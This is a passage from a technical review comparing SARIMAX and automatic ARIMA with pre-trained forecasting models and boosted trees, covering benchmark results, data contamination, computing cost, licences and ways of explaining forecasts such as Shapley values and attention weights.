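The denominator is the average error of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from one cycle earlier. If the shop's forecasts miss by 24 litres on average, and past sales differed from the same month a year earlier by 30 litres on average, MASE is 0.8. The litres cancel, so researchers can average scores across large and small series. For non-seasonal series, s is 1.

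A good forecast can have a MASE above 1. With s = 1, the denominator measures errors one step ahead, while the numerator may cover twelve steps. Even the best possible forecast of a random walk has a MASE of about 2.4 over twelve steps, because its errors grow with the horizon. The denominator is also imprecise for short records, since two years of monthly data give only twelve year-on-year differences. The ratio of two methods' scores on the same series is more reliable than either score alone.

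### The M competitions

The Theta method won the M3 forecasting competition, published in 2000, finishing ahead of the automatic Box–Jenkins (ARIMA) entries. After seasonal adjustment, Theta gives the same forecasts as simple exponential smoothing plus a drift equal to half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data. An ARIMA(0,1,1) model with a suitable constant can produce the same forecasts.

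The M4 competition compared 61 methods on 100,000 series. Slawek Smyl won with a method that combined exponential smoothing, fitted to each series, with a neural network whose weights were shared across series. The runner-up, FFORMA, averaged the forecasts of several standard methods, including ARIMA, with weights that depended on features of each series. Ebrahim and colleagues rescored the leading entries on 1,000 monthly M4 series with at least ten years of history, and added newer methods. The score in the table, where lower is better, averages MASE and a percentage error, each divided by the same measure for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

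| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 0.831 |
| Smyl's hybrid (first in M4) | 0.848 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, exponential smoothing and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |
| Theta | 0.926 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive forecast | 1.000 |

Automatic ARIMA scored about 5% worse than Smyl's hybrid, which uses a neural network. Averaging ARIMA's forecasts with those of two other classical methods closed about half of that gap.

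Flexible methods did much better in the M5 competition, held in 2020. Its data were daily sales of Walmart products, with 30,490 series at the most detailed level, along with prices and calendar events. Most of the top-ranked entries used gradient-boosted trees, according to *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026).

Related series help because one model can be fitted to all of them. Suppose a chain has 1,000 ice-cream shops, each of which has had one street festival. A separate SARIMAX model for each shop estimates the festival's effect with a standard error of about 20 litres. If the effect is the same everywhere and the shops' shocks are independent, pooling the data reduces the standard error to 20/√1,000, or about 0.6 litres. The gain is smaller if the effect differs between shops, and pooling isn't possible for an owner with only one shop.

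### TimesFM-3 on simulated series

The simulation by Ebrahim and colleagues shows where automatic ARIMA does well and badly. Their nine processes include:

- four ARIMA models, one of them seasonal
- a seasonal exponential smoothing model
- a level with a sudden jump
- growth that levels off
- occasional demand with many zeros
- an AR(1) series with GARCH shocks

They generated 200 series from each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 observations), which makes 36 scenarios. They fixed the methods and statistical tests before producing any forecasts. The classical methods received the length of the seasonal cycle, while TimesFM-3 received only the raw numbers.

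The table shows each method's average MASE divided by that of the most accurate method in the same scenario, so 1 is the best possible value. The last column leaves out the two scenarios in which a seasonal series covered only two cycles.

| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario | Worst without two-cycle series |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 | 1.62 |
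| Average of three classical methods | 1.11 | 3.00 | 2.08 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 1.19 | 3.50 | 2.72 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 | 4.69 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.20 | 5.65 | 5.65 |

In a typical scenario, automatic ARIMA was almost as accurate as TimesFM-3. TimesFM-3 was more accurate by a statistically significant margin in 11 scenarios, and ARIMA was in 9. The other 16 showed no significant difference, although the experiment could rarely detect gaps below about 6%. The main advantage of TimesFM-3 was that it never failed badly, but the researchers chose this worst-case measure after the experiment, and the measure depends on which methods they included in the comparison.

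ARIMA did worst on seasonal ARIMA data with 24 observations. The automatic search never chose a seasonal model for these series, and its average MASE was 2.28, against 1.32 for TimesFM-3 and about 1.03 for the seasonal naive forecast. But the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats last year's values, is a SARIMA model, (0,0,0)(0,1,0)12, so an owner with two years of records could avoid this failure by setting D to 1 by hand.

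With four or more cycles, the ranking reversed. Automatic ARIMA's average error was 21% to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's on the seasonal ARIMA data and 4% to 12% lower on the seasonal exponential smoothing data. ARIMA had an advantage on the seasonal ARIMA data because its candidate models included the one that generated the data. The lead was about as large when each series had its own randomly drawn coefficients. When the records also contained outliers, ARIMA led at only two of the three longer lengths, by 15% and 5%.

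On short non-seasonal series, ARIMA lost accuracy mainly because the automatic search chose the wrong orders. With 24 observations from the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes, the search produced errors 9.9% to 13.9% higher than those of an ARIMA model given the true orders. The model given the true orders beat TimesFM-3 in 15 of the 16 scenarios with ARIMA data. Nobody knows the true orders of real sales, but Makridakis and Hibon's success with a few fixed models suggests that a forecaster with a short record may do better to skip the search.

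Other pre-trained models were less robust than TimesFM-3. Their worst ratios were 2.18 for its predecessor TimesFM-2.5, 2.24 for TiRex, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for the older Chronos-Bolt. All of these except TimesFM-2.5 had a higher worst ratio than automatic ARIMA.

TimesFM-3 also lost its advantage at long horizons. Excluding the process that levels off, its worst ratio over steps 25 to 48 was 1.80, compared with 1.41 for ARIMA. On long records of the excluded process, the true series stayed near 200, but the average TimesFM-3 forecast fell to 128 by step 48. Its average MASE there was 8.37, compared with 2.51 for ARIMA and 1.11 for the seasonal naive forecast.

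The results for occasional demand show a weakness of MASE. About 70% of these observations were zero, and forecasting zero at every step gave the lowest MASE of any method. Absolute errors are smallest when the forecast is the median, which was usually zero. TimesFM-3 had a low MASE for the same reason, but a shop that used its central forecast to order a rarely sold flavour would keep running out. ARIMA did better under a measure based on squared errors, which are smallest when the forecast is the mean.

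TimesFM-3 gave somewhat better prediction intervals. Averaged over the nine processes, its 80% intervals contained between 80.2% and 83.4% of outcomes at every length. In individual scenarios the figure ranged from 58% to 92% and differed from 80% by an average of 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.6 for automatic ARIMA. After a jump in level, its intervals were about half as wide as the classical ones and still contained at least 82.8% of outcomes. However, TimesFM-3 gives no percentiles below the 10th or above the 90th, so the owner could not get a 95% interval from it directly.

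### Results on real series

On real data, the differences were mostly smaller. Ebrahim and colleagues forecast the 1,000 monthly M4 series from up to three starting dates each. TimesFM-3 had an average MASE of 0.914 and automatic ARIMA 0.923, a gap that could easily be chance. They also repeated the official M4 test with most of the history removed:

| Months of history | 24 | 48 | 96 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
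| TimesFM-3 | 1.046 | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.929 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 1.175 | 1.019 | 0.979 | 0.939 |
| Average of three classical methods | 1.096 | 0.955 | 0.947 | 0.929 |

With two years of data, ARIMA's error was 12% higher than TimesFM-3's. The gap was 6% with four years, 4% with eight and 1% with the full history, so it would probably be around 5% for a six-year record like the shop's. With four or more years, the average of three classical methods matched TimesFM-3. On the official test, the 80% intervals of both TimesFM-3 and ARIMA were slightly too narrow, containing 76% of outcomes for TimesFM-3 and 78% for ARIMA.

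A second test used 101 US macroeconomic series, such as interest rates and employment. Every method received the 240 months to December 2024 and forecast the next 18. Automatic ARIMA had the lowest average MASE, 0.540, against 0.607 for TimesFM-3, but the difference was not statistically significant. A few large errors explain much of the difference. For example, TimesFM-3 predicted that the 2024 cuts in short-term interest rates would continue much further than they did. The median MASEs were almost equal, at 0.411 and 0.426.

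None of these tests included an informative outside variable. The only outside variables TimesFM-3 received were a sine and a cosine marking the month of the year, and they made its forecasts worse in seven of eight seasonal scenarios. The study therefore compares TimesFM-3 with SARIMA rather than SARIMAX, and doesn't show how the methods would compare if both were given data on temperature, prices or holidays.

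### Benchmarks with outside variables

In *fev-bench* (2025), Shchur, Ansari and colleagues assembled 100 forecasting tasks from energy, retail, health and other fields, 46 of them with outside variables. The table shows how far each method's MASE was below that of the seasonal naive forecast, averaged over all tasks. TFT is a neural network trained separately for each task.

| Method | Reduction in error |
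|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 35.5% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 30.2% |
| CatBoost | 23.7% |
| LightGBM | 21.7% |
| TFT | 20.5% |
| Automatic ARIMA | 11.6% |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 2.3% |

These figures imply that Chronos-2's errors were about 27% lower than automatic ARIMA's, and CatBoost's about 14% lower. That is a much larger gap than on the M4 data, but the benchmark is a poor guide to SARIMAX's accuracy. Shchur and colleagues do not say whether ARIMA received the outside variables. To save time, they gave the statistical methods only the last 1,000 observations and capped the seasonal cycle at 200 steps, so these methods could not model the daily cycle in five-minute data. ARIMA also exceeded the six-hour time limit on four tasks, where it was assigned the seasonal naive method's score.

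The results also depend on the mix of tasks. Fewer than a fifth of the tasks use monthly, quarterly or yearly data, and only two of the monthly tasks, both about retail sales, have outside variables with known future values. When the researchers gave every data frequency equal weight, an ensemble of statistical methods won 52.7% of its comparisons with other methods, up from 45.5%. Both win rates are for probabilistic forecasts, scored at nine percentiles.

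The benchmark gives better evidence of how much outside variables help pre-trained models. On 42 tasks, giving Chronos-2 these variables lowered its probabilistic error by about 10%. Meyer and colleagues found a similar gain for their own model, t0-alpha, on the 30 tasks with variables known in advance. Adding the grid operator's day-ahead forecasts of demand and of wind and solar output cut the error for German electricity prices by 51%. Adding planned promotions, holidays and opening days cut the error for daily sales at a drugstore chain by 43%.

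The gains were uneven, which is consistent with the tourism competition. On 11 of the 30 tasks, t0-alpha forecast less accurately with the outside variables, by up to 15% on an electricity series with weather data. Adding prices and events changed its error on the weekly and monthly M5 data by less than 2%. Shifting the German demand and generation forecasts by 16 hours roughly doubled the error. Some gains may also be larger than a user would get in practice, because the European electricity-demand tasks treat the weather as known in advance.

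In *Chronos-2* (2026), Ansari, Shchur and colleagues compared their model with automatic ARIMA on consumer prices for 110 groups of German products from 2021 to 2025. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as ARIMA when it forecast each group separately. Forecasting related groups together, such as different kinds of food, gave it lower errors than ARIMA for most items, both 3 and 12 months ahead. The gain came from information in the related series, which a standard SARIMA model for one product group does not use.

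A test of river-flow forecasts across 1,582 German basins shows how much a pre-trained model can gain from outside variables. Chronos-2's median score rose from 0.15 without weather data to 0.68 with it, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than forecasting the average flow. Neural networks built for river flow reached 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched them only after further training on the same data.

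Comparisons within a single field could fill part of the gap. For example, Rachel Chu and colleagues (2026) compared six pre-trained models with SARIMA on 11 years of influenza data from Hong Kong. But *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data* describes systematic comparisons of statistical, machine-learning and deep-learning models as limited, and warns that they are hard to use for choosing a model because their data, error measures and designs differ. The most useful test for the shop would compare SARIMAX, boosted trees and a pre-trained model on the same monthly sales and temperature forecasts.

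### Contamination and weak baselines

A pre-trained model's training data may include the test data, a problem known as contamination. If the model was trained on Australian café spending up to 2023, a test on spending in 2015 partly measures memorization. SARIMAX avoids this problem because the forecaster fits it only to data from before the test period.

Marcel Meyer and colleagues (2025) examined 401 datasets that researchers had used to evaluate 22 pre-trained models. About 94% had appeared in the training data of at least one of the models. They also found that an overlap of 0.1% between the training and evaluation data could change the average percentage error by 8 to 29 percentage points.

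Simulated series avoid direct contamination because they did not exist when the developers trained the models. But TimesFM-3's training data include artificial series, which may come from similar processes, and simulated data lack the calendar effects and measurement errors of real sales. The macroeconomic test uses real data, and its forecast period begins after TimesFM-3's documented training data end, so the model cannot have memorised the values it is forecasting. The training data may still have included the earlier part of the series.

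For *fev-bench*, developers have to report which datasets they trained their models on. Shchur and colleagues replace a model's results on tasks that use those datasets with the scores of Chronos-Bolt. When they instead excluded one model with too much overlap and dropped ten affected tasks, the ranking stayed the same. Contamination is therefore an unlikely explanation for ARIMA's low position, provided that the developers' reports are complete.

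Weak baselines can also make flexible methods look better than they are. Critics have objected that evaluations of pre-trained models often use poorly tuned classical methods instead of the combinations that do well in competitions. A baseline's accuracy can even depend on the software used to run it. On one set of simulated seasonal series, the Python version of automatic exponential smoothing averaged a MASE of 2.41 and the R version averaged 1.04, so a researcher who ran only the Python version would have greatly underrated the method.

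Developers also tend to compare their models on benchmarks they know well. Many of the researchers who built Chronos-2 also worked on *fev-bench*, where it ranked first. That does not make the result wrong, and Google's TimesFM-3 has since overtaken Chronos-2 on the benchmark, with a probabilistic score of 48.7 against 47.3 in the comparison by Meyer and colleagues. But a model with a high average score may still forecast unusual data poorly. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, show that cutting a series into blocks of 16 values made Chronos-Bolt miss fast oscillations that a version without such blocks could follow. Testing models on held-out months of the owner's data therefore gives better evidence than a leaderboard.

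### Computing cost and licences

Automatic ARIMA is slower than its small number of coefficients would suggest, because it fits many candidate models to every series. Ebrahim and colleagues timed several methods on 200 seasonal series of 96 observations:

| Method | Time per series | Time for 1,000 series |
|---|---|---|
| Theta, one processor core | 0.009 seconds | 9 seconds |
| Automatic exponential smoothing, one core | 0.11 seconds | 2 minutes |
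| Automatic ARIMA, one core | 2.4 seconds | 40 minutes |
| TimesFM-3, ordinary processor with 12 threads | 0.047 seconds | 47 seconds |
| TimesFM-3, consumer graphics card | 0.025 seconds | 25 seconds |

None of these times matters for one shop. A retailer with thousands of products could reduce ARIMA's running time by fitting models in parallel on many cores, or by keeping the orders from an earlier search and re-estimating only the coefficients. TimesFM-3 needs about 1.3 gigabytes of memory however many series it forecasts, while an ARIMA model needs only a few numbers per series.

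Training takes far more computation than forecasting, but the developer of a pre-trained model has already done it. Training t0-alpha, which has about 102 million parameters, took 28 hours on four high-end graphics processors. Users must do the training themselves for neural networks that need it for each task, such as TFT. In *fev-bench*, TFT typically took about 14 minutes per 100 series, compared with 20 seconds for automatic ARIMA and less than a second for Chronos-2 on a graphics card.

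Licence terms can rule out a model however accurate it is. Google allows only non-commercial use of TimesFM-3's trained weights, so the shop owner would need a separate licence to use the model for planning orders. The weights of TimesFM-2.5, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2 have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. The standard SARIMAX packages in Python and R are also free for businesses to use.

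## Explaining flexible forecasting methods after the fact

An owner who chooses boosted trees or a pre-trained model for accuracy can still get a table of contributions by running a separate explanation method on the forecast. SARIMAX would lose much of its advantage if that table were as good as its own. These methods work on any model, but their numbers depend on choices that the forecast alone does not determine.

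### Shapley values for a forecast with two inputs

The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a total among the players who produced it together. In forecasting, the players are the model's inputs, and the total is the difference between the forecast and a baseline forecast.

Suppose boosted trees forecast the kiosk's July sales from June's sales and July's temperature, both of which are above average. Replacing one or both inputs with their averages gives these forecasts:

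| Inputs at their actual values | Forecast in litres |
|---|---|
| Neither | 200 |
| June's sales only | 210 |
| July's temperature only | 220 |
| Both | 250 |

If June's sales come first, they add 10 litres and the temperature adds 40. If the temperature comes first, it adds 20 and June's sales add 30. Each input's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders, which is 20 litres for June's sales and 30 for the temperature. The order matters because a hot July adds more when business is already good, and the method splits that extra gain equally between the two inputs.

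*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) lists four conditions that only the Shapley division satisfies together. The shares add up to the total, an input that never changes the result gets nothing, inputs that always contribute equally get equal shares, and an input's share in two combined games is the sum of its shares in each game.

Removing one input at a time is simpler, but it gives too little credit to inputs that contain the same information. Suppose a model averages the readings of two thermometers, which are always identical, and its squared error is 0 with both readings, 100 with one and 400 with neither. Removing either reading raises the error by only 100, so together they get credit for 200 of the 400. Shapley values give each of them 200. In *TempShap*, Zhao, Chelnokova and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in one-at-a-time scores for real forecasting models.

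Shapley values take a lot of computation, because each extra input doubles the number of combinations. One of Zhao and colleagues' datasets has 14 weather variables at each of 24 past hours, which makes 2^336 combinations, so they sample random orders of the inputs instead of evaluating every combination. Their method also divides the reduction in forecast error among the inputs, so it can explain July's forecast only once July's sales are known.

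### Why correlated lags have no single answer

The example replaced missing inputs with their averages. Other replacements are possible, and when inputs are correlated they give different results.

An AR(1) model with φ₁ = 0.8 forecasts July's sales from June's alone, but an explanation method may be given May's sales as an input too. If sales in both months were 20 litres above the mean, the July forecast is 16 litres above it. To estimate the forecast from May's sales alone, the method has to fill in a value for June. It can use the mean, which puts July's forecast at the mean as well. It can also use the correlation of 0.8 between neighbouring months, which puts June 16 litres above the mean and July's forecast 12.8 litres above.

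| How the method fills in a missing month | Credit to June | Credit to May |
|---|---|---|
| With its mean | 16 | 0 |
| With its expected value, given the other month | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| With its expected value, always adding May first | 3.2 | 12.8 |

Rozenfeld rejects the second method because it gives credit to an input that the model ignores. He shows that its result is the average of two causal accounts, one in which May's sales affect June's and one in which June's affect May's. The latter is impossible in a time series. The last row uses only the former and shows that most of July's expected surplus was already foreseeable in May, while June's new shock of 4 litres added the other 3.2 litres.

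By contrast, *shapr* (2025), the documentation for a package that calculates Shapley values, advises against treating inputs as independent, on the grounds that this often leads to incorrect explanations of real data. Replacing inputs independently can also create impossible cases, such as Rozenfeld's example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. A linear model applies the same equation to these cases as to any other, but boosted trees and neural networks may give arbitrary forecasts for combinations absent from their training data.

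Specifying what the owner wants to know resolves much of this dispute. May should get no credit in an explanation of how the model works, but it should get some in an explanation of which months contain information about July.

In *Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series*, Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado (2026) fill in missing lags with the model's own one-step forecasts. They simulated 1,000 observations from an AR(3) process with coefficients of 0.4, 0 and −0.5, then explained both an automatic ARMA model and a neural network. For both models, the most important lags were 1 and 3, the two with nonzero coefficients. Explanations can therefore recover a simple lag structure from a neural network, at least when the record is long and the true structure is known.

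### What SARIMAX provides without a separate method

For autoregressive terms and outside variables, Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni (2022), in *Feature Importance for Time Series Data*, prove that the Shapley value is

coefficient × (actual value − baseline value)

when a fixed baseline replaces each missing input. The +4 litres for a warmer July in the kiosk's table is exactly this: 2 litres per degree times 2 degrees, with last July as the baseline. The order of the inputs makes no difference, so there is nothing to average or sample.

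With SARIMAX, the owner still has to pick a baseline, and the dispute over May and June arose in an autoregressive model. But the owner can see directly from the equation that May's coefficient is zero.

A SARIMAX coefficient also applies beyond one forecast. The kiosk's 2 litres per degree holds every July, whereas the 30 litres attributed to temperature in the explanation of the boosted trees applies only to a single forecast. The owner could rerun the trees with a cooler July, and that would be enough for many practical questions. But learning whether the effect of a degree changes with the level of sales would take many runs.

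### Checking an explanation

An explanation of a forecast can look sensible and still be wrong, and researchers can rarely tell from real data alone. *Hierarchical Industrial Demand Forecasting with Temporal and Uncertainty Explanations* (Kamarthi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied demand for more than ten thousand products at the chemical company Dow, where planners wanted to know which variables and past periods mattered most and why a forecast had changed after a data update. No public dataset came with known true explanations, so the researchers planted artificial patterns in real series and checked whether explanation methods found them. Explaining one level of the product hierarchy at a time improved the accuracy of the explanations by an average of 62% when they scored all variables and 12% when they scored only the target variable.

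Testing explanations against planted patterns can also mislead. If the forecasting model never learned the pattern, an explanation that correctly leaves it out still fails the test.

The best method also varies with the data. In the preliminary results of *NVExplain* (2026), a new method passed more faithfulness checks than its competitors on exchange rates and weather. On influenza data it passed 67.1%, while integrated gradients, an older method, passed 76.1%. An owner with one short sales record would have little basis for choosing between them.

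### Attention weights

Many forecasting networks contain attention layers, which combine inputs using weights that add up to 1. If last July has a weight of 0.4 and last March has a weight of 0.02, last July did not necessarily matter twenty times as much to the forecast.

Akamatsu and Yamanaka (2026), in *When Attention Does Not Explain the Peak*, tested one such reading on electricity demand in Panama. Their network summarises the past week's demand and then spreads its attention over the weather and calendar data for the next 24 hours. They checked whether the hour with the most attention was the hour of peak demand, as a user might expect. Over 31 days it never was, and it was typically 5 hours away. The network's forecast of the peak hour was exactly right on 52% of days, with a median timing error of zero hours.

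The attention weights had a stable daily pattern that almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the weather data with averages, so the weights were not random. The forecasts from two retrained versions of the network also timed the peak better than their attention weights did, although in one the median attention error was only 1 hour. The result rules out the interpretation that attention marks the peak, but attention could still reflect useful information, since weather at noon may well help to forecast a peak at six.

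*CVTA* (2026), which presents another forecasting network, reports evidence in favour of attention. Setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero and rescaling the others increased forecast error substantially and consistently, so the network was relying on those variables. However, the weights are never negative, so they do not show direction. A large weight on temperature could accompany a higher or a lower forecast.

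Akamatsu and Yamanaka describe the same disagreement in earlier research on language. Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights could produce similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention may still offer plausible explanations, depending on what one expects of an explanation.

### Networks designed to be readable

Another approach is to build interpretable parts into the network. *N-BEATS* (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) presents two versions of a forecasting network. The generic version can produce a forecast of any shape. The interpretable version first fits a trend, restricted to a smooth polynomial of low degree, then removes it and fits a seasonal pattern made of sine and cosine waves. Its forecast is the sum of the trend and the seasonal pattern.

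| Test data and error measure | Generic | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| M4, competition score | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| M3, percentage error | 12.47 | 12.43 |
| Tourism, percentage error | 18.47 | 18.97 |

The restriction barely raised the error on the M data and raised it by half a percentage point on tourism. With it, N-BEATS shows the trend and seasonality that Hyndman finds missing from ARIMA, but it doesn't show how the history led to them. Several layers of a neural network compute the polynomial's coefficients, so the owner can see that the trend adds 10 litres but not why it adds 10 instead of 5. The scores in the table also come from the median forecast of 180 networks, which need not equal their median trend plus their median seasonal pattern.

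The Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) gives each input variable a selection weight and uses attention over time. According to *VAEneu* (2024), this lets users identify important variables, persistent patterns and significant events. But *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* (2019) describes how each variable passes through its own small network before the weighting. A weight of 0.6 for temperature therefore applies to a transformed version of temperature, and users can't convert it into litres per degree.

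### Prophet

Prophet, which Facebook released in 2017, is a regression on time with named parts:

y(t) = trend + seasonality + holidays + error

In *Forecasting at Scale*, Taylor and Letham (2017) describe Prophet, which they designed for analysts who know their business but not time-series theory. With automatic ARIMA, the analyst sets the maximum numbers of differences, autoregressive terms and moving-average terms. Taylor and Letham argue that a typical analyst will not know how to change these to fix a bad forecast. Prophet's settings include two things the analyst may know: the size of the market, which limits growth, and the dates on which growth may change, such as product launches.

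"Forecasting at Scale" uses the daily number of events that users created on Facebook as its example. Automatic ARIMA made large errors when the trend changed shortly before the forecast, and it missed the weekly and yearly patterns. The paper acknowledges that ARIMA can include seasonal regressors but objects that this makes fitting very slow and requires expertise. The example is therefore a fair criticism of the automatic defaults, but it provides little evidence about a SARIMAX model with Fourier terms.

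Prophet keeps its model simple by ignoring the correlation between neighbouring errors. If June's sales are 12 litres above the fitted curve, the kiosk's SARIMAX model adds 6 litres to July's forecast, whereas Prophet's forecast changes only if refitting moves the curve. Taylor and Letham accept that they give up "important inferential advantages" of models such as ARIMA.

A forecaster can also include most of Prophet's interpretable components in SARIMAX. Fourier terms describe the seasons, pulses describe the holidays, and a ramp starting at each product launch lets the growth rate change at that point. The autoregressive terms model what remains. Growth toward a market limit is harder to include because it is not linear in its parameters.

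### Looking inside pre-trained models

A pre-trained model has no coefficient for persistence or cycle length, but it might represent these quantities internally. Yang, Dong and colleagues tested this in *Dynamical Parameters* (September 2026) on nine models: Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, TimesFM-3, Toto, Moirai, Sundial, Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL. They generated series from thirteen known processes, including trends, cycles, mean reversion and seasonal autoregression. By default, each model received 256 values and forecast the next 16.

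The researchers first tested whether a simple linear formula could recover a quantity, such as the slope of a trend, from the network's internal numbers. They then tested whether the forecast responded correctly when that quantity changed, by generating pairs of histories with identical shocks that differed in one quantity. If one history grows by 2 litres a month and the other by 3, the slopes of their forecasts should differ by 1 litre a month.

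Both scores compare the model with an ideal observer who knows the type of process. A score of 1 means the model matches that observer, and a negative response means the forecast moved the wrong way.

| Quantity | Chronos-2: recovery | Chronos-2: response | TimesFM-3: recovery | TimesFM-3: response | Timer-XL: recovery | Timer-XL: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of a trend | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.00 | −0.82 |
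| Frequency of a cycle | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Persistence around a mean | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.74 |
| Seasonal autoregression | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.23 |

Testing nine models on seven processes, each with one changing quantity, gave 63 combinations. Recovery was above 0.95 in 42 of them, but the median response was 0.46, and only 15 responses came within 20% of the ideal. Timer-XL is the clearest example of the problem, because the slope could be recovered almost perfectly from its internal numbers, yet a steeper history produced a flatter forecast. TimesFM-3 responded almost ideally to the slope, even though the linear formula could barely recover it. Finding a quantity inside a network is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the forecast to use it properly.

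The third test changed the internal numbers directly. The researchers used the correct answer to calculate a small edit that should produce the right change in the forecast, and this worked in all 63 combinations. When they had to predict the edit from the network's internal state without the answer, the median response fell to 0.58, compared with 0.23 for a fixed edit that ignored the individual series. Changing the history moved the internal numbers in a direction almost unrelated to the successful edits. The networks can therefore produce the right forecasts, but changing the data often doesn't make them do so.

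These edits do not identify a control for persistence comparable to φ₁. Edits aimed at deliberately mismatched targets usually had an equally simple structure, so the simple structure is not specific to persistence.

The comparison also sets a somewhat harsh standard for the networks, because a SARIMAX forecast would not match the ideal observer perfectly either. A SARIMAX user has to choose the orders and estimate φ₁ from the same noisy history. But in SARIMAX, anyone can read the estimated φ₁ and calculate exactly how it affects the forecast. The study did not cover outside variables, and its results on real data varied. When the researchers added an artificial trend to measurements from an electricity transformer, the typical response was negative, but a strong trend added to electricity consumption data gave a response of 0.89.

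### Rudin's argument and the reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin rejects explaining black-box models after the fact when decisions can seriously harm people. She argues that an explanation cannot match the black box in every case, because if it did, people could use the explanation instead. She also argues that a readable model is often about as accurate when the inputs are well organised and meaningful. She concludes that people should use the readable model from the start.

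The first premise applies only partly to Shapley values, since they add up exactly to the forecast they explain. But the boosted trees' shares of 20 and 30 litres cannot be used to calculate the forecast for any other July. De Felice and colleagues add that post-hoc methods often describe computations in terms that experts do not use. For example, a doctor can reason about the onset of a rapid heartbeat but not about the importance of "timestep 47".

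The reply extends Lipton's point about trust by arguing that tested performance can justify it without transparency. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because patients improved. The argument suits forecasting unusually well because each month's result can be compared with the forecast. An owner whose pre-trained model has beaten SARIMAX on held-out months has a good reason to use it, whatever its internal numbers mean.

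However, a track record covers only the conditions in which the forecaster collected it. Lipton's pneumonia model, for example, would have failed only once hospitals acted on it. If a rival shop opens, a forecaster using a SARIMAX model can add a step regressor at once, while one using an unreadable model may have to wait for errors to accumulate.

The second premise also holds better for some forecasts than for others. Choosing SARIMAX sacrifices little accuracy on a single monthly series with a long history, but a retailer with thousands of related products may lose more accuracy than readable coefficients justify.

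### What US bank supervisors expect

Banks use models to forecast quantities such as deposits and loan losses. In April 2026, the US Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on such models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It applies to statistical models and to AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it covers both SARIMAX and boosted trees. It is less clear whether it covers pre-trained forecasting models, because some of them generate forecasts in much the same way as language models generate text.

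The guidance does not require banks to use interpretable models. It sets no "enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticise a bank just for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices.

It describes sound practice as checking a model's design and assumptions, comparing its output with real outcomes and monitoring it over time. Where a theoretical review is impractical, it suggests alternatives such as interpretability measures or comparison with other models. A bank could therefore support a flexible forecasting model with Shapley values, a SARIMAX benchmark or both.

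Banks need to scrutinize models from outside suppliers in the same way, including the data used to develop them, but suppliers may keep some of that information secret. A bank that fits its own SARIMAX model already has all of this information.
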